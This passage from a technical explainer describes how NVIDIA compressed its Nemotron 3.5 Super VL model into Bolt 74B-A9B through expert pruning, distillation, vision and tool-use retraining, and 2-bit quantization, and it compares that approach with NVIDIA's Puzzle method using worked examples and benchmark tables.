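\end{aligned}$$

Lowering top-K alone saves 2.86 billion active parameters. Narrowing the nine remaining experts then saves another 0.09 to 0.85 billion. The low figure assumes every layer has the largest expert width in Bolt, and the high figure assumes every layer has the smallest. When the top-K saving is counted first, it accounts for 77% to 97% of the combined reduction.

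*Nemotron 3 Super* reports 12.7 billion active parameters for the March model, which has the same layer dimensions as Super VL. Subtracting both reductions leaves 9.0 to 9.7 billion, consistent with the "A9B" in Bolt's name.

NVIDIA fixed top-K at 9 in every layer before the search. Its technical report has no results for other values, so it is unclear how much accuracy a top-K of 12, for example, would have preserved.

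### Training and its cost

NVIDIA ran the search on sequences of 8K tokens, with the same data mixture as for the ranking. The architecture router settled within 8 billion tokens, or about 480 training steps. NVIDIA then fixed the layer sizes and continued distillation for another 64 billion tokens at 8K and 48 billion at 128K, bringing the total to 120 billion.

The work took 128 GPUs about 64 hours, or roughly 8,200 GPU-hours. The token count is about half a percent of the 25 trillion tokens NVIDIA used to pretrain Nemotron 3 Super. This comparison makes the method look slightly more efficient than it is, because the method needs a fully trained parent and Bolt went through more training afterwards.

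The recipe came from earlier experiments in which Taghibakhshi and colleagues narrowed the hidden width of Nemotron 3 Nano by 15%. Without retraining, the narrowed model averaged 51.67 on their benchmarks. After 15 billion tokens of distillation on 70% fine-tuning data and 30% pretraining data, it averaged 73.41. Distillation on fine-tuning data alone gave an average of 72.51.

The method of extending the context also affected the average score. Training on another 10 billion tokens at a context length of 49K raised the average to 74.40, while the same amount at 8K lowered it to 72.37. Training at 49K from the start gave 73.70 and took more compute. The differences between these recipes are only a point or two, whereas retraining itself added more than 20 points.

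### How much accuracy the cut cost

After all 120 billion tokens, the compressed model averaged 54.74 on nine benchmarks, compared with 57.58 for Super VL. That is a relative loss of 4.94% for a model with 39% fewer parameters.

NVIDIA measured this figure on an intermediate model, before the training that restored vision and agent skills and before quantizing the weights, so neither the BF16 version nor the 24GB version will score exactly the same. The figure is still useful because it shows how much damage from the cut remained after distillation, separate from the effects of later steps.

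The average is a rough measure because it gives equal weight to nine quite different tests, one of which, GDPval-AA v2, is scored as an index instead of a percentage. NVIDIA also ran the comparison itself.

### Puzzle, NVIDIA's other method

In July 2026, three months before Bolt, NVIDIA published a model of almost the same size that it had made in a different way. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA cut Nemotron 3 Super from 120.7 to 75.3 billion parameters, and from 12.8 to 9.3 billion active parameters. NVIDIA designed the resulting model, Puzzle-75B, for servers with many simultaneous users, where speed matters as much as size.

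Puzzle first builds a library of possible replacements for each layer, such as the same layer with fewer experts. It then tests each replacement separately in an otherwise unchanged parent. Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*, measured the damage as the change in the model's internal vectors just before the output layer. An integer program, which is an optimization over yes-or-no choices, then selects one option per layer. In its simplest form:

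$$\min_{y}\sum_{l,j}s_{l,j}\,y_{l,j}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{l,j}c_{l,j}\,y_{l,j}\le C,\quad \sum_j y_{l,j}=1 \text{ for each layer } l,\quad y_{l,j}\in\{0,1\}$$

Here $s_{l,j}$ is the damage from option $j$ in layer $l$, $c_{l,j}$ is the memory or time that option uses, and $C$ is the limit on the total. Suppose two layers can each take 3, 2 or 1 GB. The damage at those sizes is 0, 1 or 2 for the first layer and 0, 4 or 9 for the second. With 4 GB available, shrinking both layers to 2 GB gives a total damage of 5. Shrinking the first to 1 GB and keeping the second at 3 GB gives 2, so the program selects that option.

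Bercovich and colleagues removed a quarter of the experts this way from gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and found the early expert layers far more important than the later ones. Puzzle-75B, by contrast, kept the most active capacity in certain middle and late layers, so NVIDIA evidently could not have relied on a general rule about which layers to spare.

The weak point of the method is the addition of separate damage scores. Cutting one layer changes the input to every later layer, so two cuts that look harmless separately may do real damage together. For Puzzle-75B, Bercovich and colleagues dealt with this by cutting in three rounds and measuring the damage again before each one:

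| Round | Cut, relative to the parent | Distillation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expert weights to 75%, Mamba state to 75% | 24 billion tokens |
| 2 | Expert weights to 60% | 43.2 billion tokens |
| 3 | Experts run per token to 50% on average | 52.8 billion tokens |

The three-round version averaged 69.05 across ten benchmark scores, compared with 68.48 for a version cut in one step. The average gain was small, but the gain reached 2.2 points on a test of reasoning over long documents.

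The rounds total 120 billion tokens, the same as Bolt's entire distillation. Puzzle-75B was then trained on up to 100 billion more tokens at a 128K context and up to another 100 billion at 512K, followed by reinforcement learning on software tasks. Bercovich and colleagues do not state how many GPU-hours this took.

With both models at about four bits per weight, Puzzle-75B averaged 70.74% on NVIDIA's benchmarks, compared with 71.93% for Nemotron 3 Super. On tasks with long outputs, a server with eight B200 GPUs produced 2.03 times as many tokens in total with Puzzle-75B as with Nemotron 3 Super, while giving each user 100 tokens per second. A single H100 GPU could hold eight conversations of a million tokens each with Puzzle-75B, up from one with Nemotron 3 Super.

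Star Elastic handles interactions between layers more directly than Puzzle, because it shrinks all the layers at once and trains on the combined result. Puzzle is more flexible. NVIDIA can solve its integer program for a new target size without repeating the measurements, although the new model would need its own distillation. Puzzle's library can also include different kinds of layers, not just smaller versions of the originals. For gpt-oss, it included attention layers limited to the most recent 8,192 tokens.

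Puzzle also varied top-K by layer, from 4 to 18 with an average of 11, whereas Bolt uses 9 in every layer. Bercovich and colleagues also made a faster version of Puzzle-75B, with top-K at a fifth of the parent's value and a hidden width 7% smaller, and trained it together with the full model using Star Elastic. When the faster version both processed the prompt and generated the answer, the average on a set of common benchmarks dropped from 79.9 to 72.8. When it only processed the prompt and the full model generated the answer, the average was 78.7. The drop is not due to top-K alone, because the hidden width also changed, but it suggests that a much lower top-K would have reduced Bolt's scores.

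NVIDIA also tried shortening the 1,024-number vector that the experts work on, but this worked no better than making the same cuts to expert width and top-K. The available software for 4-bit expert layers would also have required a length of 512, which was too large a cut. Bolt keeps the vector at 1,024.

### Why the two results do not show which method is better

Puzzle-75B lost 1.7% of its parent's average score and Bolt lost 4.9%, which looks like a clear win for Puzzle. The two figures come from very different comparisons, though:

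| | Bolt | Puzzle-75B |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nemotron 3 Super |
| Routed experts per layer | 240 to 496 | 512 |
| Routed-expert width | 1,536 to 2,560 | 1,280 to 2,688 |
| Top-K | 9 | 4 to 18 |
| Mamba state size | 128 | 96 |
| Distillation | 120 billion tokens | 120 billion, plus up to 200 billion at long context |
| Average score, parent to compressed model | 57.58 to 54.74 | 71.93 to 70.74 |
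| Stage at which NVIDIA measured it | Before later training, 16-bit weights | After all training, about 4-bit weights |

The two parents have the same basic dimensions but very different training. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA built the newer one, Super VL, by starting from Nemotron 3 Super, distilling the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra into it over a trillion tokens, and then training it further on software work, vision and tool use. Super VL scores 61.94% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, compared with 39.61% for Nemotron 3 Super. Because Super VL has more skills, removing the same number of weights may also damage more of them.

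The benchmarks also differ. Puzzle-75B's average includes several tests on which both it and its parent score above 90%, such as finding facts in very long texts. Scores this high can differ only slightly, so including these tests lowers the relative loss.

To compare the methods fairly, NVIDIA would have to apply both to the same parent, with the same target size and number of training tokens, and test the resulting models on the same benchmarks at the same stage.

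## How vision, tool use and coding were restored

After the cut, Bolt stayed fairly close to Super VL on text, but its vision needed repair. NVIDIA trained it on images in two rounds, then used reinforcement learning to improve its tool use and coding.

### Why the cut damaged vision

NVIDIA compressed only the language part of Super VL and used distillation to recover its scores on text benchmarks. The vision encoder kept all its weights, so the damage to vision arose where the two parts meet.

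When a user supplies a photo, the encoder and the projector, which NVIDIA also calls the vision adapter, turn it into vectors of 4,096 numbers. These vectors enter the language model alongside those for the words of the prompt, and the same expert layers process both. Super VL was trained to interpret image vectors with its full set of experts. Bolt has fewer, narrower experts and runs fewer of them per token, and distillation changed the remaining weights. The image vectors still fit because NVIDIA kept the hidden width, but the language model no longer responds to them as it did in Super VL.

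The ranking of experts may have added to the damage because it depends heavily on the sample data. If NVIDIA's sample contained few images, experts that mainly process images would have ranked low.

### Retraining the adapter

NVIDIA reattached the parent's vision encoder and first trained only the adapter. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* lists about 6.6 million image samples per pass through the data. Around 2.5 million were Chinese documents for learning to read printed text. Another 2 million were English examples of captioning, counting, answering questions about pictures and reading documents. About 1.7 million were web images from the CC3M collection, with new captions written by Qwen3-30B. The rest included PDFs and tables. NVIDIA used no video or text-only examples at this stage.

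Leaving out text-only prompts was safe because they never pass through the adapter, so this training could not change Bolt's answers to them. The repair is also limited, because a better adapter changes the vectors that the language part receives but not how the language part processes them.

### Fine-tuning the whole model

NVIDIA next trained the encoder, the adapter and the language part together by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. It reused the parent's fine-tuning data, about 54.1 billion tokens in 7.3 million samples. Vision data made up 47.5% of the original mixture, and NVIDIA gave it more weight for Bolt.

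NVIDIA assembled much of this data with particular benchmarks in mind:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Data aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot Pro | Finding buttons and other items in screenshots | About 10.1 billion tokens |
| WebArena | Completing tasks on websites | About 9.5 billion tokens |
| CharXiv | Reading charts | A small amount |
| BabyVision | Basic visual reasoning | A small amount |
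| AIME, GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics, advanced science questions | Text generated by Kimi K3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, SciCode | Command-line work, scientific programming | Text generated by Kimi K3 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | Text generated by Kimi K3 |
| MCP-Atlas | Using external tools | A very small number of task records generated by GLM 5.2 |

The Kimi K3 data also targeted APEX and the chat leaderboard LMArena, and NVIDIA added small sets for web browsing and multi-page documents. The emphasis on screens and websites fits a model meant to operate a computer.

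Kimi K3 comes from Moonshot AI and GLM 5.2 from Z.ai, both Chinese developers. Bolt had learned from Super VL by matching its probabilities, but it learned from these two models only through text they had written. Text carries less information than probabilities, but Bolt can learn from it even when the other model uses a different vocabulary. Using this text raises the licensing question of whose terms apply to it. Data built around a benchmark may also raise the benchmark score more than it improves the underlying skill.

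### Merging checkpoints with SLERP

Heavy training on one kind of data can weaken a model's other skills. NVIDIA therefore merged the fine-tuned checkpoint with the earlier one in which only the adapter had changed. It found that the merged model had more balanced text and vision skills than the fine-tuned checkpoint. Merging combines the corresponding weights of two models into a single set, so the new model is no larger than either.

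The simplest way to merge is to average each pair of weights. NVIDIA used spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), which treats each set of weights as an arrow and rotates one towards the other:

$$\text{SLERP}(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b};t)=\frac{\sin((1-t)\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\mathbf{a}+\frac{\sin(t\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the two sets of weights, $\Omega$ is the angle between them, and $t$ runs from 0 (all $\mathbf{a}$) to 1 (all $\mathbf{b}$). For example, if each model had only two weights, with $\mathbf{a} = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{b} = (0, 1)$, their average would be (0.5, 0.5), which shrinks the length from 1 to 0.71. SLERP at the halfway point gives (0.71, 0.71), which keeps the length at 1.

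The advantage over plain averaging was probably small for Bolt. The fine-tuned checkpoint started from the adapter-only checkpoint, and fine-tuning usually changes the direction of the weight vector only slightly. At an angle of 10 degrees, plain averaging shortens the vector by only 0.4%. The choice of checkpoints mattered more, because merging the fine-tuned checkpoint with its starting point moved the language weights part of the way back to where they had been before the vision-heavy training.

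### Reinforcement learning

In fine-tuning, the model learns from finished examples. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earn a high reward more likely. Reinforcement learning suits agent work, where many different sequences of steps can lead to the right result and a program can often check it automatically.

For tool use and software tasks, NVIDIA used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group. In the standard version, attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the score:

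$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

Suppose the model tries to fix a bug 16 times. Four attempts pass the tests and get a reward of 1, and the other twelve get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. Rarer successes are reinforced more strongly, so if only one attempt had passed, it would have scored +3.87. If all 16 had passed or all had failed, every score would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task, so GRPO needs tasks that the model can solve some of the time.

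In a tutorial on training Super VL, Bolt's parent, to fill in customer-support forms in a browser, NVIDIA (2026) used GRPO to raise the success rate from 50% to 85% on 20 tasks kept out of training. On one task, the original model found the right customer and entered the details correctly, but saved the request with normal priority instead of urgent. After training, the model set the priority before saving. It solved seven tasks that it had previously failed and still solved all those it had passed, but the 20 tasks came from a single workflow, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

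Chat replies are harder to reward because no program can check whether an explanation is clear. For these, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained to reflect human preferences, rates the replies. Bolt's second model was a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its assessment instead of only producing a number. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA had already used a large generative reward model to improve chat in an earlier model. Bolt's reward model shares its name with the largest model in the family, which has 550 billion parameters according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

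The reward for Bolt also included a penalty for long reasoning. For example, if two replies both earn 0.8 for quality, but one uses 2,000 reasoning tokens and the other 6,000, a hypothetical penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens would reduce their rewards to 0.7 and 0.5, so training would favour the shorter one. On a laptop, where every token takes noticeable time, shorter reasoning can reduce the wait as much as a faster chip would. However, the model may learn to stop too early on problems that need more reasoning.

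### Practice with tools

To train tool use, NVIDIA built a simulated server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to call outside programs such as a calendar or a database. Each task required several calls, and the model read each result before making the next call. A training batch contained 32 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts in total.

This raised Bolt's score on the 500 public tasks of MCP-Atlas from about 48% to 56%, a gain of about 40 tasks, which is too large to put down to luck. The finished BF16 version scored 55.60%, compared with 51.20% for its larger parent, Super VL. That lead is only 22 tasks and is less certain than the gain from training, but it suggests that this stage added new ability as well as repairing damage.

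More training did not raise the official MCP-Atlas score further, partly because of how the benchmark counts success. It splits each task into claims that a correct answer should support, scores each claim, and averages the scores to get the task's coverage. A task passes only if its coverage reaches 0.75. If Bolt goes from three correct claims out of eight to five, coverage rises from 0.375 to 0.625, but the task still fails. NVIDIA found that average coverage kept improving while the pass rate stayed flat, and it left open whether a longer run would have pushed more tasks over the threshold.

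The hidden improvement matters to a user only if a partly finished task is useful. Finding five of eight facts for a report saves the user some work, but a bank transfer is useful only when all eight steps are complete.

### Practice with software tasks

The software training was larger. Each update of the weights used 1,024 attempts, 16 at each of 64 tasks. An attempt could run to 196,608 tokens, including everything the model read. That limit is 1.5 times the 128K context for which NVIDIA planned Bolt's memory use. If every attempt had reached it, one update would have used about 200 million tokens, twelve times as many as a distillation batch. NVIDIA also tuned this stage to reduce the number of tokens and tool calls Bolt needed to finish a job.

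The training also helped on PinchBench, a set of practical agent tasks, where Bolt reached up to 90.4% averaged over ten runs. Super VL scored 90.25%, so Bolt had little left to recover by the end. The size of the improvement is unclear without a score from just before this training.

Other agent and coding tests give a more mixed picture of the BF16 version:

| Benchmark | Super VL | Bolt, BF16 version | Difference |
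|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 51.20 | 55.60 | +4.40 |
| PinchBench | 90.25 | 90.35 | +0.10 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 71.50 | 70.00 | −1.50 |
| SciCode | 47.27 | 44.49 | −2.78 |
| Tau3 Banking (customer service) | 19.85 | 17.01 | −2.84 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 61.94 | 53.93 | −8.01 |

Bolt matches or beats its parent on MCP-Atlas, which NVIDIA targeted directly with reinforcement learning, and on PinchBench, which improved as a side effect. Bolt trails its parent most on Terminal-Bench 2.1. NVIDIA had a terminal environment for reinforcement learning but used it only to generate examples for the later quantization step, not to train the BF16 version. That may explain part of the gap, though command-line work could also depend more on the experts that NVIDIA removed.

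After reinforcement learning, NVIDIA merged checkpoints once more to produce the BF16 version.

### How much vision came back

NVIDIA credits the adapter training and the vision-heavy fine-tuning with restoring Bolt's scores on vision benchmarks, and reports little or no loss on text. The recovery was incomplete on WebArena, where Bolt's BF16 version scored 50.25% and Super VL scored 57.40%, a difference of about 58 of the benchmark's 812 tasks.

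In NVIDIA's test, the model saw each web page as a screenshot and could take up to 100 steps per task. It had to read the page, plan, keep track of what it had done and recognize when it was finished. Weaker planning may therefore explain some of the 7 points Bolt lost. Bolt lost about as much on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists mostly of text-based tasks.

Bolt's losses are also likely to be larger on other visual tasks, because about 9.5 billion tokens of its fine-tuning data targeted WebArena and only small amounts covered charts and multi-page documents. It may therefore have kept a smaller share of its parent's ability to read scientific figures than of its parent's ability on WebArena.

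Video understanding is the least certain part of the restored vision. NVIDIA describes Super VL as built to understand video, and Unsloth lists video among the inputs Bolt accepts. But the adapter training used only still images, and the vision datasets NVIDIA names for fine-tuning cover screens, web pages, charts, documents and visual reasoning. The parent's data may also have included video. NVIDIA's table of final benchmark scores has no video test.

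Models usually receive a video as a series of still frames, so Bolt can probably still read a sign or identify an object in a clip. It may have trouble following events across frames. A clip of someone putting a cup on a table can contain almost the same images as a clip of someone picking it up, but in the opposite order, and the adapter training gave Bolt no practice in telling such clips apart.

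## How the expert weights were reduced to about two bits each

Bolt takes 148 GB in BF16 and about 22 GB after quantization. Roughly 118 of the 126 GB saved came from the experts, which NVIDIA reduced from 16 bits per weight to 2.0625 using IQ2_XXS, a format from the llama.cpp project.

### How IQ2_XXS stores a weight

IQ2_XXS encodes eight weights together. If each weight were stored separately in two bits, it could take only four values, and no bits would be left for a scale.

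*Tensor Encoding Schemes*, a reference page on llama.cpp's formats, describes a super-block of 256 weights, divided into eight blocks of 32, each with four groups of eight. For each group, the file stores an 8-bit index into a codebook, a fixed table of 256 patterns. Each pattern gives the sizes of the eight weights without their signs, and each size is 8, 25 or 43. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible patterns, which would take 13 bits to number, but the codebook contains only 256 of them, so 8 bits are enough.

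The signs take seven bits per group instead of eight. Every group must have an even number of minus signs, so the program can work out the last sign from the other seven.

| Part of a block of 32 weights | Bits |
|---|---|
| Four codebook numbers, 8 bits each | 32 |
| Four sets of signs, 7 bits each | 28 |
| One scale | 4 |
| Total | 64 |

That is exactly two bits per weight. Each super-block also has a 16-bit scale of its own, which adds the remaining fraction:

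$$\frac{8\times 64+16}{256}=2.0625$$

To read a weight back, the program combines the two scales and multiplies by the size and the sign:

$$w = \pm\, d\cdot\frac{0.5+s}{4}\cdot q$$

Here $d$ is the super-block's scale, $s$ is the block's 4-bit scale (0 to 15), and $q$ is the size from the codebook. If $d$ is 0.0032 and $s$ is 2, the combined scale is 0.002, and the three sizes stand for 0.016, 0.050 and 0.086. One group in such a block might look like this:

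| Original weight | Size from the codebook | Stored sign | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.052 | 25 | + | 0.050 |
| −0.047 | 25 | − | −0.050 |
| 0.015 | 8 | + | 0.016 |
| 0.018 | 8 | + | 0.016 |
| −0.013 | 8 | − | −0.016 |
| 0.017 | 8 | + | 0.016 |
| 0.004 | 8 | − | −0.016 |
| −0.016 | 8 | − | −0.016 |

Seven of the weights are restored to within 0.003 of their original values. The weight listed seventh changes from 0.004 to −0.016, because the group had three minus signs and must have an even number. The converter flips the sign whose change does the least harm, usually that of a small weight. It can also use an importance matrix, which estimates from sample text how much each weight affects the output. If signs were random, about half of all groups would need a flip.

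llama.cpp divides each row of a matrix into super-blocks, so the length of a row has to be a multiple of 256. All four expert widths in Bolt meet this condition, but the parent's width of 2,688 does not. NVIDIA doesn't give this as a reason for the widths it allowed in the search. Still, Super VL's own experts could not have used IQ2_XXS throughout without some padding.

In the Hugging Face discussion *What 2bit quantization approach are you using?*, the developer of IQ2_XXS acknowledged that another method, AQLM, has slightly lower error at exactly two bits. For Bolt, the choice of format probably mattered less than the training that followed.

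### Which parts kept more bits

NVIDIA used NVFP4, at 4.5 bits per weight, for the Mamba layers' input and output matrices. It used Q8_0 for the attention matrices, the token embedding, the output layer and the matrices that shorten and expand vectors around the experts. Q8_0 stores each weight as an 8-bit integer, and every 32 weights share a 16-bit scale, which comes to 8.5 bits per weight.

NVIDIA says the mixture meets the memory limit without hurting the model's abilities, which is plausible. Moving all the Q8_0 parts to two bits would save about 1.4 GB, and moving the Mamba matrices would save another 1.3 GB, but both changes would introduce errors into parts of the model that process every token. An error in a Mamba layer can also persist, because the layer carries its summary forward from one token to the next. An error in a routed expert affects only the tokens sent to that expert,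 and eight other experts contribute to the same result.

The shared experts don't fit this explanation. They also process every token, yet NVIDIA stored them at two bits. Storing them in NVFP4 would have added 0.54 GB, more than the 0.17 GB left in the budget.

### A larger model at two bits or a smaller one at four

NVIDIA's central claim about Bolt is that a larger model at low precision beats a smaller one at higher precision in the same memory. The memory a model needs is its number of parameters times the bits per parameter, and *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) compares models for which this product is equal. In the space Bolt uses for 68 billion expert weights at two bits each, NVIDIA could have fit about 31 billion at 4.5 bits.

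*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* reports that NVIDIA tested this trade-off and found the larger, coarser model better, but it gives no scores from that test and no figures from the experiments behind the choice of loss function, learning rate and training data. The case therefore depends on research by others, starting with the two papers NVIDIA cites.

*ParetoQ*, a study from Meta by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), provides the stronger support. They trained eight models, with 125 million to 8 billion parameters, at several precisions, and adjusted the training and rounding method for each precision. A two-bit model with a billion parameters took less space than a four-bit model with 600 million and scored 1.8 points higher on common-sense tests. Two-bit models also generally beat four-bit models of equal size on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. Two and three bits performed about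 equally well, so the study supports going below four bits more clearly than going all the way to two.

*QuEST* (Panferov, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives more qualified support. The researchers trained small models from scratch at low precision and estimated how many full-precision parameters each low-precision parameter was worth. When they quantized both the weights and the activations (the numbers passed between layers), a parameter was worth 0.70 at four bits but only 0.16 at two. Two two-bit parameters take the same memory as one four-bit parameter but were together worth only 0.32, so four bits was much better.

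They got the opposite result when they quantized only the weights, with two bits performing best. This second experiment is the relevant one for Bolt, since IQ2_XXS compresses the weights and leaves the activations at higher precision. But the models in it had 30 to 200 million parameters, and Bolt has at least 370 times as many.

Later research mostly supports NVIDIA. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) fits a formula for a model's loss at different precisions and concludes that, with a fixed amount of memory, adding parameters helps more than adding bits per parameter. It also finds that unevenly spaced values work better than evenly spaced ones, especially at very low precision. That finding does not support IQ2_XXS, whose values (±8, ±25 and ±43) are almost evenly spaced.

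*LiftQuant* (2026) covers larger models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters. Its low-bit models performed only about as well as a hypothetical four-bit model that takes up the same memory and loses no accuracy from quantization. A real four-bit model would do slightly worse, so the low-bit models would have some advantage, but a much smaller one than NVIDIA's description suggests.

The clearest evidence against two bits comes from *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025), which examines models quantized without retraining. At two bits, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters failed on every kind of task. Models with at least 4 billion could still recall and apply knowledge if small groups of weights shared a scale, but their reasoning collapsed regardless of the settings. Bolt uses small groups, with one scale for every 32 weights.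 More importantly, NVIDIA retrained it, so the result shows the risk of quantizing to two bits without retraining.

A reasoning model's KV cache grows with its output, so memory also limits how long its reasoning can be. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models on competition mathematics. Below 8 GB, using memory for a larger model worked better than using it for longer output. Above 10 GB, the best configurations all allowed more than 20,000 tokens of output. Bolt largely avoids this trade-off because 20,000 tokens take only about 82 MB in its cache.

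NVIDIA also has a four-bit model in the same size class, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which it compressed from 66 GB to 22 GB, mostly with four-bit weights and QAD. The 24 GB version of Bolt scores 86.43% on GPQA Diamond, and Lightning scores 75.57%. That fits NVIDIA's claim, but Lightning has a different origin and activates 3 billion parameters per token instead of 9 billion, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of bit width.

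These studies make two bits a reasonable choice for a model that will be retrained at that precision. They don't establish how much better it is than four bits in a model like Bolt. Liu et al. and Panferov et al. used dense models, in which every weight processes every token, and it is unclear how well their findings transfer to a model with hundreds of small experts.

NVIDIA also expects speed to increase in proportion to the compression, at least for a single user. Liu and colleagues measured a smaller gain on an H100 graphics card. For models of up to 8 billion parameters, two-bit weights were barely faster than four-bit weights, because converting them back took up the time saved. Even on a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, two bits were only 1.24 times as fast as four. Their software and format differed from NVIDIA's, so Bolt may do better.

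### Training the model at two bits

Simply rounding a model to two bits usually ruins it. Liu and colleagues report that Meta's LLaMA-3 8B averaged 74.6% on five common-sense tests at 16 bits, but 35.7% after rounding to two bits, about what random guessing would give. With AQLM, the two-bit average was 64.1%. With Liu and colleagues' own method, which trains the model at two bits, it was 71.2%.

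In this kind of training, the program usually keeps a precise copy of every weight. On each pass through the model, it rounds the copies to values the format can store, computes the output with the rounded values, measures the error, and adjusts the precise copies. For example, if a copy is 0.031 and the nearest available values are 0.016 and 0.050, the program rounds it to 0.016. If many small adjustments raise the copy to 0.034, past the midpoint of 0.033, the program rounds it to 0.050 instead. Rounding has no useful slope for training to follow, so the program calculates the adjustments roughly as if no rounding had taken place.

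NVIDIA's version, QAD, measures error against a 16-bit teacher. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026), an earlier NVIDIA paper, describes using the method at four bits to restore several Nemotron models to nearly their 16-bit accuracy. For Bolt, NVIDIA changed the loss, the learning rate and the data.

#### The Jaccard loss

NVIDIA compared several ways of measuring the mismatch between teacher and student, including the KL divergence it had used while cutting the model. It found that the Jaccard loss worked best at two bits:

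$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Jaccard}} = 1-\frac{\sum_v \min\big(p_s(v),\,p_t(v)\big)}{\sum_v \max\big(p_s(v),\,p_t(v)\big)}$$

Here $p_s(v)$ and $p_t(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to token $v$. The top of the fraction measures how much the two sets of probabilities overlap, and the bottom measures how much they cover together. Take three possible tokens:

| Token | Student | Teacher | Smaller value | Larger value |
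|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The loss is 1 − 0.8/1.2, or about 0.33. Identical probabilities would give a loss of 0, and probabilities with no overlap would give 1. NVIDIA trained the student on this loss alone, without adding a loss for predicting the actual next token in the text.

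NVIDIA does not explain why this loss did better, but it may have helped that the loss gives less weight to rare tokens. In the example above, the KL divergence is about 0.11. Suppose instead that the student matches the teacher closely except on one rare token, to which the teacher gives a probability of 0.01 and the student one in a million. The KL divergence is then about 0.08, almost as high as before, while the Jaccard loss falls to 0.02. A two-bit student can't match its teacher everywhere, so a lower penalty on rare tokens lets training focus on the likely ones, which the student will produce.

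#### Learning rate and data

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. NVIDIA had found that rates around $5\times10^{-6}$ worked best for four-bit QAD. At two bits, the best rate was twice as high, $1\times10^{-5}$. NVIDIA raised the rate to that level over the first 1.2 billion tokens, then lowered it gradually over the next 25 billion. Liu and colleagues also trained two-bit models at twice the rate they used for three- and four-bit ones.

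A higher learning rate makes sense when the available values are far apart, because a weight has to move further before its stored value changes. Liu and colleagues found that training changed the weights by 10% to 20% in total at three and four bits, which they describe as compensating for rounding errors. At two bits the change was about 40%, which they describe as rebuilding the model's internal representations.

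This difference could also explain why the choice of data mattered more for Bolt. NVIDIA's earlier paper reported that, at four bits, QAD training remained stable even on random tokens. A four-bit student is already close to its teacher and needs only small corrections. If a two-bit student has to relearn many of its skills, it will mainly recover those that its training text exercises. For Bolt, NVIDIA used the fine-tuning data from the previous stage, attempts recorded during reinforcement learning, and text generated by the 16-bit model.

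#### Two teachers

NVIDIA chose a 16-bit checkpoint from the software-task training as the first teacher because of its high accuracy. The student trained with this teacher on 26 billion tokens, and its scores improved across benchmarks between 10 and 26 billion.

More training might still have helped, because the average routed expert in Bolt processed only about 0.5 to 1 billion of the 26 billion training tokens. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, two-bit models stopped improving at around 30 billion tokens, close to NVIDIA's total, but those were dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

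The second teacher was the finished BF16 version, which answers in fewer tokens after further reinforcement learning. To make the two-bit student more concise too, NVIDIA trained it with this teacher on 10 million tokens of chat data, fewer than the 16.8 million in a single batch of the earlier distillation. So little training can change traits such as answer length, but it is unlikely to have restored much knowledge. NVIDIA doesn't report how much this stage shortened the model's answers.

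### What the 24GB version lost

NVIDIA tested both versions on the same benchmarks:

| Benchmark | BF16 version | 24GB version | Difference | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience accuracy (factual recall) | 21.80 | 16.90 | −4.90 | −22% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 28.73 | 25.30 | −3.43 | −12% |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, an index) | 31.13 | 28.47 | −2.66 | −9% |
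| SciCode | 44.49 | 41.02 | −3.47 | −8% |
| MCP-Atlas | 55.60 | 52.20 | −3.40 | −6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 53.93 | 50.98 | −2.95 | −5% |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 67.38 | 64.06 | −3.32 | −5% |
| BrowseComp | 70.00 | 66.75 | −3.25 | −5% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 68.71 | 66.17 | −2.54 | −4% |
| PinchBench | 90.35 | 87.82 | −2.53 | −3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 88.83 | 86.43 | −2.40 | −3% |
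| Tau3 Banking | 17.01 | 17.01 | 0.00 | 0% |
| WebArena | 50.25 | 50.86 | +0.61 | +1% |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | 56.14 | 61.27 | +5.13 | +9% |

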